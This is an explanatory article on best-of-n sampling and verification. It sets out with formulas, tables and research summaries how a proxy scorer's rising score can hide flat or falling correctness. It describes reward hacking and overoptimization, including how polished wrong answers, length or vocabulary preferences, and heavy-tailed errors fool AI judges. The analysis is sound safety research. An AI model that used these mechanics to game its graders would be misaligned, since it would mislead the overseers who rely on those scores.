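# Test-time verification: telling gains in correctness from gains in the judge's score

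## What choosing among several answers can and cannot improve

Best-of-n sampling can get better answers from an AI model without retraining it. The model generates n answers to the same question, a second program scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The method works because a language model's output is partly random. A model that attempts the same mathematics problem eight times may get it right only three times, and a reliable way of identifying the correct attempts would make it much better at solving problems.

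In 2022 OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* described best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers, as perhaps the simplest way to optimize a stand-in for what one wants. WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing question-answerer, did better by returning the best of 64 answers than after reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. Companies have since used best-of-n for headline results. Anthropic's figure of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a set of 500 software bugs came from several parallel attempts at each bug. According to Research & Development World, the company discarded patches that broke visible tests and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest.

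*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes choosing among several answers as a short algorithm that draws n answers independently from the same model, scores each one, and returns the answer with the highest score. Each answer is called a candidate, and whatever ranks them is the scorer. The scorer gives each candidate a proxy score, which stands in for true quality, meaning what the user wants from the answer, such as a correct result or a working program. Measuring true quality requires something other than the scorer that made the choice.

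### Scorers in use

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. Unit tests compare a program's outputs with the expected ones on a limited set of inputs, so a program that fails on other inputs can still pass. A trained verifier is a model that has learned from solutions labeled right or wrong to estimate the chance that a new solution is right. A reward model, usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, gives each answer a single number. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade an answer or compare two.

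*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classes proof checkers as oracles, but not unit tests or AI judges, because both of those accept some wrong answers (false positives). Rejecting right answers matters less. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses a scorer that only accepts or rejects, and concludes that these rejections slow progress but don't cap it, because more samples make up for them. Strictly, this holds only when the scorer has no false positives. If it has some, each right answer it rejects increases the share of wrong answers among the answers it accepts.

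### Why the score goes up regardless

The highest of several scores is never below their average, whether the scorer is good or useless. If a scorer ignores the answer and draws a random number uniformly between 0 and 1, the mean score of the highest-scoring of n candidates is n/(n+1). This mean rises from 0.5 with one candidate to 0.9 with nine and 0.99 with 99, but the chosen answers are correct exactly as often as they were with one.

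Real scorers carry some information, which makes the problem harder to see. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. Likewise, a candidate can score highest because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. Usually both contribute, and the score doesn't show how much each did. If selection raises the mean reward from 4.1 to 6.9, for example, that increase alone doesn't show whether correctness improved.

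### The random pick and the perfect pick

When correctness is measured separately from the score, the scorer's accuracy can be compared with two reference points. The first is the expected accuracy of picking a candidate at random, which equals the average share of candidates that are correct and stays the same however many candidates there are. The second is coverage, the share of questions for which at least one of the n candidates is correct. A perfect scorer would reach this accuracy because it would pick a correct candidate whenever there was one. The selection gap is coverage minus the accuracy of the candidates the scorer chose.

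Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, measured all of these on 100 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer terminal. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made 32 attempts at each task. A random pick succeeded on 42.0% of tasks and a perfect pick on 85.0%. The chosen attempt succeeded on 54.2% of tasks when Qwen3.5-9B judged its own attempts, and on 64.6% when the much stronger GLM-5.2 was the judge. Qwen3.5-9B therefore recovered 28% of the difference between random and perfect picks, and GLM-5.2 recovered 53%. GLM-5.2 still left a selection gap of about 20 points, which means that on about 20% of tasks it chose a failed attempt when a working one was available.

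One task from a second benchmark in the same work is a more extreme case. Only one of the 32 attempts was correct, but Qwen3.5-9B scored 31 of them as successes. It chose the correct attempt 3% of the time, no better than picking at random. GLM-5.2 chose the correct one every time from the same 32 attempts.

Coverage counts lucky guesses as well as answers reached by sound reasoning. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates coverage from a large pool of N candidates per question. If c of them are correct, the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one correct candidate is 1 − (N−c choose k)/(N choose k), and the paper averages this over the questions. On a four-option multiple-choice question, blind guessing gives 90% coverage with eight candidates, and no scorer could be expected to recover much of that. Brown and colleagues checked for lucky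 results in school mathematics by reading 105 chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers. Over 90% were sound, so a scorer had sound reasoning to find there.

A net gain can also include losses. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, let different scorers choose from the same five programs per coding problem, over 2,888 runs. The first program, equivalent to a random pick, was correct in 72.33% of runs, and a perfect pick would have been correct in 84.07%. An AI judge from the same model family reached 75.83%. It replaced an incorrect first program with a correct one in 199 runs, but did the reverse in 98. Choosing by the visible tests that came with the problems reached 80.47%, with 235 failures corrected and no losses. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the perfect pick was only about three points above the baseline, because in most pools all five answers were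 the same. No scorer can improve much on the baseline there, so a disappointing result is little evidence about the scorer's quality.

### What can happen as n grows

The mean proxy score rises with n in every case, or at worst stands still. True quality can do several things.

Correctness may rise along with the judge's score. This normally happens with a proof checker, because each newly found proof solves another problem. Brown and colleagues report that the share of real software issues a model solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The same tests selected and graded the patches, so the 56% measures coverage (the share of issues for which at least one patch passed) and is only as trustworthy as the tests.

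The quality of the selected answer may level off as the number of candidates grows. On competition-style mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000, and coverage climbed from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy with reward models or majority voting (returning the most common answer) was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The selection gap therefore grew from about 42 points to 57.

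As the judge chooses among more answers, their true quality may rise and then fall, as some experiments on mathematics problems have found. The decline is called overoptimization when the judge's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Quality may also fall from the start if the features that earn a high score go with wrong answers across the whole range of scores. For example, a scorer may reward length on questions where the long answers are the confused ones. Khalaf and colleagues describe another pattern, in which quality falls at first and later recovers.

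### An example with numbers

Suppose half of a model's candidate answers are correct, and the scorer gives each of these a 5. Another 49% are plainly wrong and get a 3. The last 1% are wrong but confidently written and neatly formatted, and the scorer gives them a 9.

The chosen answer is correct when the pool contains at least one correct candidate and no polished one. The chance that none of the n candidates is polished is 0.99^n, which includes the 0.49^n chance that all n are plainly wrong. The chosen answer is therefore correct with probability 0.99^n − 0.49^n. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a general formula for any scorer with graded scores, and this result is a special case of it.

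| n | Chosen answer correct | Coverage | Selection gap | Mean score of chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 4.06 |
| 6 | 93% | 98% | 6 points | 5.2 |
| 64 | 53% | 100% | 47 points | 6.9 |
| 256 | 8% | 100% | 92 points | 8.7 |

Accuracy peaks at n = 6, and from n = 69 onwards picking a candidate at random would be more accurate, yet the last column improves steadily throughout. This is reward hacking, scoring well through the scorer's errors instead of through quality. Here it results from selection alone. The model has not learned anything about the scorer or how to exploit it, but larger pools are more likely to contain a rare kind of answer that the scorer overrates.

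The usual quality check on a scorer is rank accuracy, which is how often it puts a correct candidate above an incorrect one for the same question. This check would not reveal the defect. In the example, rank accuracy is 98% at every n, because 49 out of every 50 wrong candidates are of the plain sort. Rank accuracy weighs all wrong candidates equally, whereas best-of-n selects only the highest-scoring candidate. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Whether or Where?* that at n = 64 about half of all selections come from the top 1% of scores, so a defect confined to that 1% can decide the outcome while barely changing any average.

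The example is designed to fail. In public pools of 32 candidates per question, covering five tasks and many reward models, Gui and colleagues found that such failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. This is reassuring for moderate n but weaker evidence about large n, because a rarer defect shows up only at larger n. If one candidate in a thousand were polished, instead of one in a hundred, accuracy would still be 97% at n = 32 and would not drop to 50% until n was close to 700.

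### Noise, taste and a different goal

People say that a scorer is "imperfect" and mean at least three different things by it, with different consequences for selection. (A scorer that adds two points to every answer is also inaccurate, but harmlessly so. As Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out, it still ranks the answers exactly as true quality would.)

A noisy scorer makes random errors, so it might score the same answer differently a second time. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in their software benchmark had flaky tests, which could pass a patch on one run and fail it on the next. In a related error, AI judges favor whichever answer comes first, or second, in the prompt. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) handles this by presenting each pair in both orders and choosing at random if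 the verdicts disagree. Noise makes selection less effective, but repeated scoring reduces it, and as long as it affects right and wrong candidates in the same way, it cannot make the chosen answer worse on average than a random pick.

Taste is a judge's consistent preference for some feature other than quality, such as length, a confident tone or a familiar format. Repeated scoring doesn't correct for it, because the same answer gets the same undeserved marks each time, and often from other judges too. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges, far more agreement than independent errors would produce. Taste alone can also raise a score substantially. In a case that Wahi describes, an automatic revision of a model's prompt introduced the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate for the model's explanations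 rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision in identifying defects did not change. The revision changed the prompt rather than choosing among candidates, but best-of-n would also favour candidates that happened to use that vocabulary. Users can also introduce a taste deliberately. When Guan and Du added a weighted criterion for brevity to their judges' instructions, the selection shifted to shorter solutions from the same pool.

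A scorer may be accurate about something other than correctness. A reward model that perfectly predicts which answers people will like may still misjudge which answers are true, and OpenAI expressed the same reservation about human preferences themselves. Test suites that never check memory use have the same fault. The fault can also come from how the scorer is chosen. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) compared ways of choosing a scorer for answers about 400 videos. When the scorer had to pick the best of five answers, accuracy was about five points lower if it had been chosen for catching false denials of events than if it had been chosen for catching false statements closely matched in content to true ones.

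The polished answers in the example could belong under either of the last two headings, depending on what the scorer was meant to measure. If it was meant to grade correctness, the 9 is a mistake that a better scorer would correct. If it was meant to predict what readers like, the 9 may be accurate, in which case improving the scorer's accuracy would not lower it.

### Where independent evidence comes from

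Researchers have used several kinds of evidence about true quality. Probability theory predicts how quality changes with n if one assumes a distribution for the scorer's errors. In simulated experiments, a larger reward model provides the labels that are treated as true, which makes them easy to produce but replaces human judgment with a model's. Mathematics problems come with answer keys, and for code, a stricter test suite can expose faulty programs that passed the original tests. When there is no answer key, a second automatic scorer can grade the chosen answers, though it may share the first scorer's biases. Experimenters can also change the scorer's input, for instance by hiding the question, and check whether the scores change as they should. People can grade the chosen answers, but this is slow and reflects their own preferences. An operator who has labels for a sample of candidates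 can check the top-ranked ones directly before deciding how large n should be.

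## What probability theory predicts when the top-scored answer is chosen

The accuracy of best-of-n at every n can be calculated from one curve, which gives the true quality of a model's answers at each rank in the scorer's ordering. The calculation is short. Finding the curve for a real scorer is harder, and most of the theory works out which curves different kinds of scoring error would produce.

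### From ranks to accuracy

Suppose a model answers one question a million times and the scorer ranks the answers. Each answer's rank u is the share of answers that score below it, so the median answer has u = 0.5 and the best-scoring answers have u close to 1. Q(u) is the average true quality of the answers at rank u. If quality means correctness, Q(u) is the share of those answers that are correct.

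A fresh answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so it falls below u with probability u. Because the model generates its candidates independently, all n of them fall below u with probability u^n. This is also the chance that the highest-ranked candidate falls below u. The derivative, n·u^(n−1), is therefore the probability density of the winner's rank. Weighting the quality at each rank by this density gives

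V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to u = 1,

where V(n) is the expected true quality of the chosen answer. Gui and colleagues build their analysis on this identity, which they trace to earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues.

In the example with 1% polished wrong answers, the plainly wrong answers fill the bottom 49% of ranks, the correct answers the next 50%, and the polished ones the top 1%. Q(u) is therefore 1 for u between 0.49 and 0.99, and 0 elsewhere. Only that range contributes to the integral, which equals 0.99^n − 0.49^n, the formula used for the table of results for that example.

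A new candidate changes the outcome only if it outranks the current top-scored candidate. A step in the curve at rank u therefore matters only if the best of the first n candidates ranks below u, which has probability u^n, and the new candidate ranks above u, which has probability 1 − u. In the example, Q steps up by 1 at 0.49 and down by 1 at 0.99, so going from n to n + 1 candidates changes accuracy by 0.49^n × 0.51 − 0.99^n × 0.01. The sixth candidate raises accuracy by about half a percentage point. The seventh lowers it by about a quarter of a point, and every later candidate lowers it further.

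### What the identity implies

The formula does not include the scores themselves. If the scorer gave the polished answers a 5.1 or a 900 instead of a 9, accuracy would be the same at every n, although the mean score of the chosen answers would be very different. For the same reason, Wahi's scorer that is off by a constant can never make the expected quality of the chosen answer fall as n grows, so error in a scorer does not by itself lead to overoptimization.

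As n grows, the weight shifts to higher ranks. For all but the smallest n, the winner comes from the top 1/n of the model's answers about 63% of the time, so the top tenth of the curve matters most with ten candidates and the top thousandth with 1,000. Gui and colleagues show that if two curves differ only in the top fraction δ of ranks, and quality runs from 0 to 1, their values of V(n) differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n, which is never more than nδ. The example reaches this limit. If the top 1% of answers were correct instead of polished and wrong, accuracy would be 6 points higher at n = 6 and 92 points higher at n = 256.

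Quality can fall as n grows only if Q(u) falls somewhere, because adding candidates can only move the winner up the ranking. Gui and colleagues prove the stronger result that V(n) has no more turning points than Q(u). If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V also has a single peak, and the first n at which another candidate stops helping is the best n overall.

The same holds for the average over many questions, but the averaged curve can be more complicated than any single question's curve. If quality peaks at low ranks on easy questions and at high ranks on hard ones, the average may change direction several times. The best overall n can then be too large for some questions and too small for others.

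Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking at inference time by a threshold. Beyond it, true quality is lower than at the threshold, although the expected proxy score goes on rising and the chosen answers go on moving away from the model's usual output. In the example, setting the derivative of V(n) to zero puts the threshold at 6.06. They distinguish four patterns by the slope of Q at its two ends:

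- If Q rises at both ends, quality improves throughout.
- If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, quality improves and then declines, which is reward hacking.
- If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, quality drops and later recovers, a pattern they call "reward grokking".
- If it falls at both ends, selection does harm from the second candidate onwards.

Their theorem that V(n) has at most one turning point is too broad because it covers every bounded measure of true quality. Suppose the top-scored 0.01% of answers in the example were correct. Accuracy would still peak at about 93% at n = 6 and fall below 6% at n = 500. As n grew further, these correct answers would be chosen more often, and accuracy would rise to 63% at n = 10,000. V(n) has two turning points here because Q has more than one. The four patterns are a complete list only when Q has at most one turning point.

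In practice, Q must be estimated from a finite pool of answers. With K labelled answers to each question, one can calculate the average accuracy of best-of-n over all n-answer subsets of the pool, for every n up to K. Predicting accuracy beyond K requires further assumptions. Gui and colleagues prove that, for any pool size and any tolerance, there is another accuracy curve that stays within that tolerance of the original at every n up to K but eventually becomes no better than a random pick. Labelling more questions makes the estimates up to K more precise but doesn't extend them beyond K, because K answers to a question cannot resolve ranks much finer than 1/K.

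### How far selection moves the output

Researchers often plot quality against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of n. This quantity measures how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the model's own distribution. It is the average, over the chosen answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made them. At rank u that factor is n·u^(n−1), and averaging its natural logarithm over the winner's rank gives

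KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The formula gives 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses it to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning on the same axis, and the paper's largest experiment, with n = 60,000, reaches about 10. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the original model even when n is very large.

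The formula is exact when no two answers tie. In general it is an upper bound, as Wahi states. For example, a model that always produces the same answer has a divergence of zero no matter how many candidates it generates.

### Regression to the mean

To predict the shape of Q, one needs a model of the scorer's errors. The simplest is score = quality + error, where the error is random and unrelated to the quality. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of an answer with a given score is

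average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Gao and colleagues use this formula to show how selection splits its effort between quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors vary just as much, so the fraction is one half. The best-scoring of 100 candidates then scores about 3.5 points above average, but its quality is only about 1.8 points above average. With 1,000 candidates the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The true gain is half the apparent one at every n, and it never reverses. (The fraction is also the square of the correlation between score and quality. A scorer with a correlation of 0.7 delivers about half of the gain it reports, and one with a correlation of 0.5 delivers a quarter.)

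Ordinary regression to the mean explains why the top-scored answer's quality falls short of its score, but not why quality would decline as selection gets heavier. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, quality as measured by a larger reward model did eventually decline. They concluded that either the noise was of another kind or something other than noise was involved. They mainly suspect that heavy selection finds answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length and keep favouring it after extra length stops helping.

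### When large errors are less rare

Scorers may also make large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts. Gui and colleagues worked out the consequences when errors are independent of quality and quality has a fixed maximum. The argument is simplest when answers are either right (quality 1) or wrong (quality 0). An answer with a score of s then has an error of s − 1 if it is right and s if it is wrong. The odds that it is right are the odds before scoring multiplied by p(s−1)/p(s), where p is the probability density of the error. How best-of-n behaves at large n depends on how this ratio changes as s increases.

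When the judge's errors are normally distributed, the likelihood ratio of a right answer to a wrong one grows without limit as the score rises. An error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a very high score almost certainly belongs to a right answer. Laplace errors become rarer by the same factor with each additional point, so the ratio is constant and a higher score adds no confidence. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student-t distribution, an error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99. The ratio therefore approaches 1, and an extreme score provides almost no evidence about whether the answer is right.

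The table below gives the chance that an answer is right given its score, when the model is right half the time and the errors in the score have a scale of 1. In the last row, the errors on wrong answers have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1.

| Type of error | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 10 | Accuracy of the chosen answer as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 92% | over 99.9% | Keeps improving towards 100% |
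| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | Levels off at 73% |
| Student-t, one degree of freedom | 71% | 67% | 55% | Rises, then returns to the random pick |
| Normal, larger on wrong answers | 67% | 45% | under 0.1% | Rises, then falls towards zero |

The last row drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality, and it has the worst outcome even though every error is normally distributed. At extreme scores, the spread of the errors matters more than the quality of the answer, because the spread affects the squared-score term in the log-probability, while quality affects only the linear term. As n grows, the chosen answers therefore come increasingly from the quality level where the scorer's errors vary most. If that is the worst level, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking an answer at random.

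These results describe what happens as n grows without bound, and some of them appear only at very large n. Under normal errors, the share of wrong choices shrinks more slowly than any power of n, so later improvements require many more answers. Under Student-t errors, with half the answers right, Gui and colleagues put the best n at 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three, and 22 to 24 for five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed the best n, though it did change the peak accuracy. With 30 degrees of freedom, the distribution is so close to normal that their simulations showed no decline up to n = 512, although the theory implies that accuracy must eventually fall.

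The simulations, which used 20,000 sets of candidates for each setting, otherwise matched the predictions. Student-t errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom caused a decline even when the correlation between score and quality was 0.95, while independent normal and Laplace errors caused none. Normal errors that were largest on bad answers caused a decline in four of six settings, one of which still had a rank accuracy of 83%. The simulations check the algebra but provide no evidence about the kinds of errors that real scorers make.

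Even if nearly all of the judge's scoring errors are normally distributed, a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors will eventually produce all the extreme scores as the number of candidate answers, n, grows. The chosen answer then becomes no better than a random pick. Halving the share of heavy-tailed errors roughly doubles the n at which their effect begins to show.

Scoring errors that are independent of quality cannot push accuracy below that of a random pick in the limit. Accuracy falls much lower in the example with polished answers because only wrong answers receive the undeserved 9. If right answers were polished just as often, half of the polished answers would be right, and accuracy would settle at 50%.

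### The best right answer against the best wrong one

Best-of-n picks a right answer exactly when the highest-scoring right candidate scores higher than every wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this comparison with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the maximum of a large sample behaves.

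With two candidates, the scorer affects the result only through its rank accuracy, the probability A that it scores a right answer above a wrong one. If a share p of answers is right, the chosen answer is right with probability p² + 2p(1−p)A, which is higher than p whenever A is above one half. With many candidates, only the extreme scores matter. If the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, then with enough candidates the top score almost always comes from the group with the larger spread, whichever group has the higher mean. Reward hacking then occurs when right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more.

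The top scores of the two groups draw level at roughly

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

n* is very sensitive to the spreads. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is about 3,000. The formula approximates the n at which the wrong answers catch up, and accuracy may not peak at exactly that n.

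Yano and colleagues combine the direction of change from one candidate to two with the direction at large n, and arrive at the same four patterns that Khalaf and colleagues derived from the slopes of Q. They also show why a selection gap can persist to large n even with a sound scorer. The chance that a pool contains no right answer, (1−p)^n, shrinks exponentially. When scores are normally distributed and accuracy approaches 100% as n grows, the chance of choosing a wrong answer shrinks only about as fast as a power of n, and sometimes more slowly. Coverage can therefore be far higher than accuracy even though both have the same limit.

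Yano and colleagues also examined scores from real reward models, using 10,000 answers per problem. Right answers generally had the higher mean, while wrong answers often had the larger variance, which they take as possible evidence that reward hacking is frequent. But a larger variance is weak evidence that wrong answers get the highest scores. Wrong answers include broken and nonsensical ones, and very low scores for those would increase the variance without putting any wrong answer near the top of the ranking. The variance determines the shape of the upper tail only if the scores are normally distributed.

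### Guarantees from the average error

Another approach is to work out how bad the outcome can be when only the scorer's average error is known, with no assumption about how the errors are distributed. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) define this error, ε², as the squared difference between score and true quality, averaged over the model's own answers to a question. They then study how far the chosen answer falls short, in expected quality, of the output of some better model.

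The shortfall depends on a "coverage coefficient", C, which is different from the coverage defined earlier. C measures how unusual the better model's answers are for the original model, so a higher C is worse. It is the average, over the better model's answers, of each answer's probability under the better model divided by its probability under the original model. If the original model is right 5% of the time, and the better model gives only those right answers in the same proportions, every ratio is 20, so C is 20.

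Whatever method one uses to choose an answer, and for any achievable C of at least 16, Huang and colleagues prove that there is a combination of scorer and true quality for which the shortfall is at least

¼ × √(C × ε²).

With C = 20 and a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, this is 11 points. Generating more candidates doesn't help, because the scores lack the necessary information. The theorem describes the worst case, though. Many scorers with the same average error would do better, and the theorem doesn't establish how common the bad cases are.

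For best-of-n, they prove that once n is large enough compared with C, the shortfall is at most about C/n + √(n × ε²), ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because selection can make an answer up to n times as likely, so the average squared error on the chosen answers can be up to n times ε². The guarantee gets worse once n passes the critical n, where the two terms balance.

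Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the actual shortfall is of the order of √(n × ε²), so the bound isn't merely loose. A small average error therefore doesn't guarantee that a large n is safe. Because the construction can differ from one n to the next, it doesn't show how a single scorer's performance declines as n grows.

With the best n, the guaranteed shortfall of best-of-n shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the limit for any method shrinks in proportion to ε. For a typical error of 0.01, these are 0.046 and 0.01, before constants. Huang and colleagues designed a more cautious selection rule that reaches the limit. Best-of-n almost reaches it too, if no answer is vastly more likely under the better model than C suggests. This condition holds in the example with C = 20, where all the ratios are equal, so for plain correctness a cleverer rule could improve only a little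 on best-of-n with a well-chosen n in the worst case.

Squared error is poorly suited to judging scorers for best-of-n, which uses only the ranks of the scores. Wahi's scorer is off by the same constant c on every answer, so its choices are as good as choices by true quality. But its squared error is c², so the bound for best-of-n allows a shortfall that grows with n.

### Counting wins instead of points

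*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) replaces squared error with pairwise error, the share of pairs of the model's answers that are ordered differently by score and by true quality. A pair tied on one measure but not the other counts half. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the pairwise error, and Wahi's scorer has a pairwise error of zero.

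Sriraman and Block also measure success differently, by the win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is better than a single fresh answer from the same model, with ties counting half. By this measure, when n is well chosen, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest that any method can guarantee. They suggest that this partly explains why this simple method works well in practice.

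Reward hacking is still possible, because the bound contains a term that grows roughly as n times the pairwise error. In the example, the pairwise error is about 1.5%. One percentage point comes from pairs of a right answer and a polished wrong one, and half a point comes from pairs of wrong answers that should tie. The product reaches 1 at about n = 67, and from there the bound guarantees nothing. Accuracy in the example drops below that of a random pick at n = 69, but the close match is partly luck because this calculation leaves out the bound's constants.

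For answers that are simply right or wrong, the win rate contains the same information as accuracy. It equals 50% plus half the gain in accuracy over a random pick. In the example, it is 71% at n = 6 and 29% at n = 256. The two measures differ when quality comes in degrees. The win rate reflects how often the chosen answer is better but not by how much, so losing with a disastrous answer counts the same as losing with a slightly clumsy one. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in average quality. They defend the win rate by arguing that reward models learn from comparisons and that dialogue and creative writing may have no true numerical quality. This argument works well for chat but is weak for medical advice, where the size of a rare mistake matters most.

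### Assumptions that real scorers break

The assumption that a scorer's errors are independent of answer quality does the most damage when it fails. A scorer that favours length or confident wording makes errors that depend on the answer, and those features may accompany right answers on some questions and wrong answers on others. The bias is harmless or even useful in the first case, but in the second it can push accuracy below that of a random pick, which independent errors would not cause in the limit. Theory cannot predict which effect a given scorer's bias will have, so finding out requires labelled answers.

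It is almost impossible to verify that errors are normally distributed in the upper tail. A few dozen answers per question can show that errors look normal in the middle of the range, but the result at n = 10,000 depends on roughly the top 0.01% of answers. The normal model is therefore a reasonable guide to how much of a moderate gain in the judge's score is real, but a poor basis for deciding that a very large n is safe.

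The derivations also assume that scores never tie, but an AI judge that grades from 1 to 10 may give its top mark to many candidates. Choosing at random among tied answers averages Q over the tied group, so accuracy stops changing once nearly every pool contains an answer with the top mark. In the simplest case, a test suite only passes or fails programs. If half of the programs are correct, and the suite passes all of these and 10% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 91% as n grows and stays there. Accuracy would decline only if wrong programs passed more often than correct ones on some questions, or if the tie-break favoured wrong programs. A tie-break that chooses the shortest passing program, for instance, adds a second scorer with its own curve.

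Finally, the identity requires the model to generate its candidates independently and the scorer to grade each one without reference to the others. An agent that reads its earlier attempts before trying again violates the first condition. A tournament in which an AI judge compares candidates in pairs violates the second, because the same answer may win in one pool and lose in another, depending on its opponents. Without a fixed rank for each answer, there is no single curve Q from which to calculate V(n), and the only way to learn how accuracy changes with n is to run the tournament at each size.

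## Experiments in which a second model stands in for the truth

Theory doesn't determine the shape of a real scorer's quality curve, and measuring it with human graders is expensive. The answer a scorer picks from 1,000 may be only slightly better or worse than the one it picks from 300, so each point on the curve needs many labels, and comparing scorers takes many curves. In 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of human graders. This "gold" model labels the data used to train smaller reward models, the proxies, and later grades the answers the proxies choose. Its score counts as the truth by definition, so finding the true quality of any answer takes only one run of the model.

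### The 2022 experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same instruction, the gold model scored both, and Gao and colleagues always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons, held back 10% for testing, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

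They then ran best-of-n against each proxy and recorded the gold score of every chosen answer. They shifted the scores so that an average answer scored 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. As n grew, the gold score rose to a peak and then declined, while the proxy score went on rising. A short formula fitted the gold scores:

R(d) = d(a − b·d), with d = √KL,

where R is the gain in gold score over an average answer, and KL is log n − (n−1)/n, as before. The coefficient a is the slope at the start, before heavy selection does any damage. The coefficient b sets how fast the gain wears away. The slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, so the peak lies at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. The whole gain is gone at d = a/b, where KL is four times its value at the peak.

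With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at one standard deviation when d = 2, which corresponds to a KL of 4 and an n of about 147. The gain changes very slowly with n. It is 0.83 at n = 10, 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. If a/b were 10% higher, the best n would more than double, to about 340, but using 340 when the best n is 147 would lose only 1% of the gain. Halving b would move the peak to an n of about 24 million.

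Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. A successful forecast is better evidence than a good fit to old data. Still, the theory does not imply this particular formula, which cannot hold for every n if quality has a minimum. The proxy's own score, the only one an operator without gold labels sees, was harder to forecast. A straight line in d did not fit it, and extrapolations came out too low.

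Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller b and reached higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues interpret b as the loss from choosing answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. They attribute the gap between a and the steeper slope of the proxy score to regression to the mean. This interpretation fits the curves, but they did not test it separately.

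The effect of training data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped, and it generally helped larger proxies faster. Four passes over one set of comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, whereas a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher score. A 6-billion-parameter model writing the answers gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL for both.

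### Scoring with several proxies

If proxies make different mistakes, combining several of them should remove some of the errors that selection exploits. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n up to n = 12,500. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the training labels, to roughly match how often human annotators disagree. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data with different random seeds. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average to penalize disagreement.

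Suppose four proxies give a candidate a 1 and the fifth gives it a 6, while all five give a rival 1.8. The first candidate wins on the average, by 2 to 1.8, but the rival wins on the lowest score and on the penalized average. Subtracting 0.5 times the variance, the multiple that worked best for best-of-n, lowers the first candidate's average to 0 and leaves the rival's at 1.8.

With proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles beat the average single proxy by up to about 30% in final gold score when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, using the plain average still led to overoptimization. The two cautious rules showed no decline in gold score at any n tested. These percentages are for the largest n, where a single proxy has the most chances to err, so they overstate the advantage over a single proxy with a well-chosen n.

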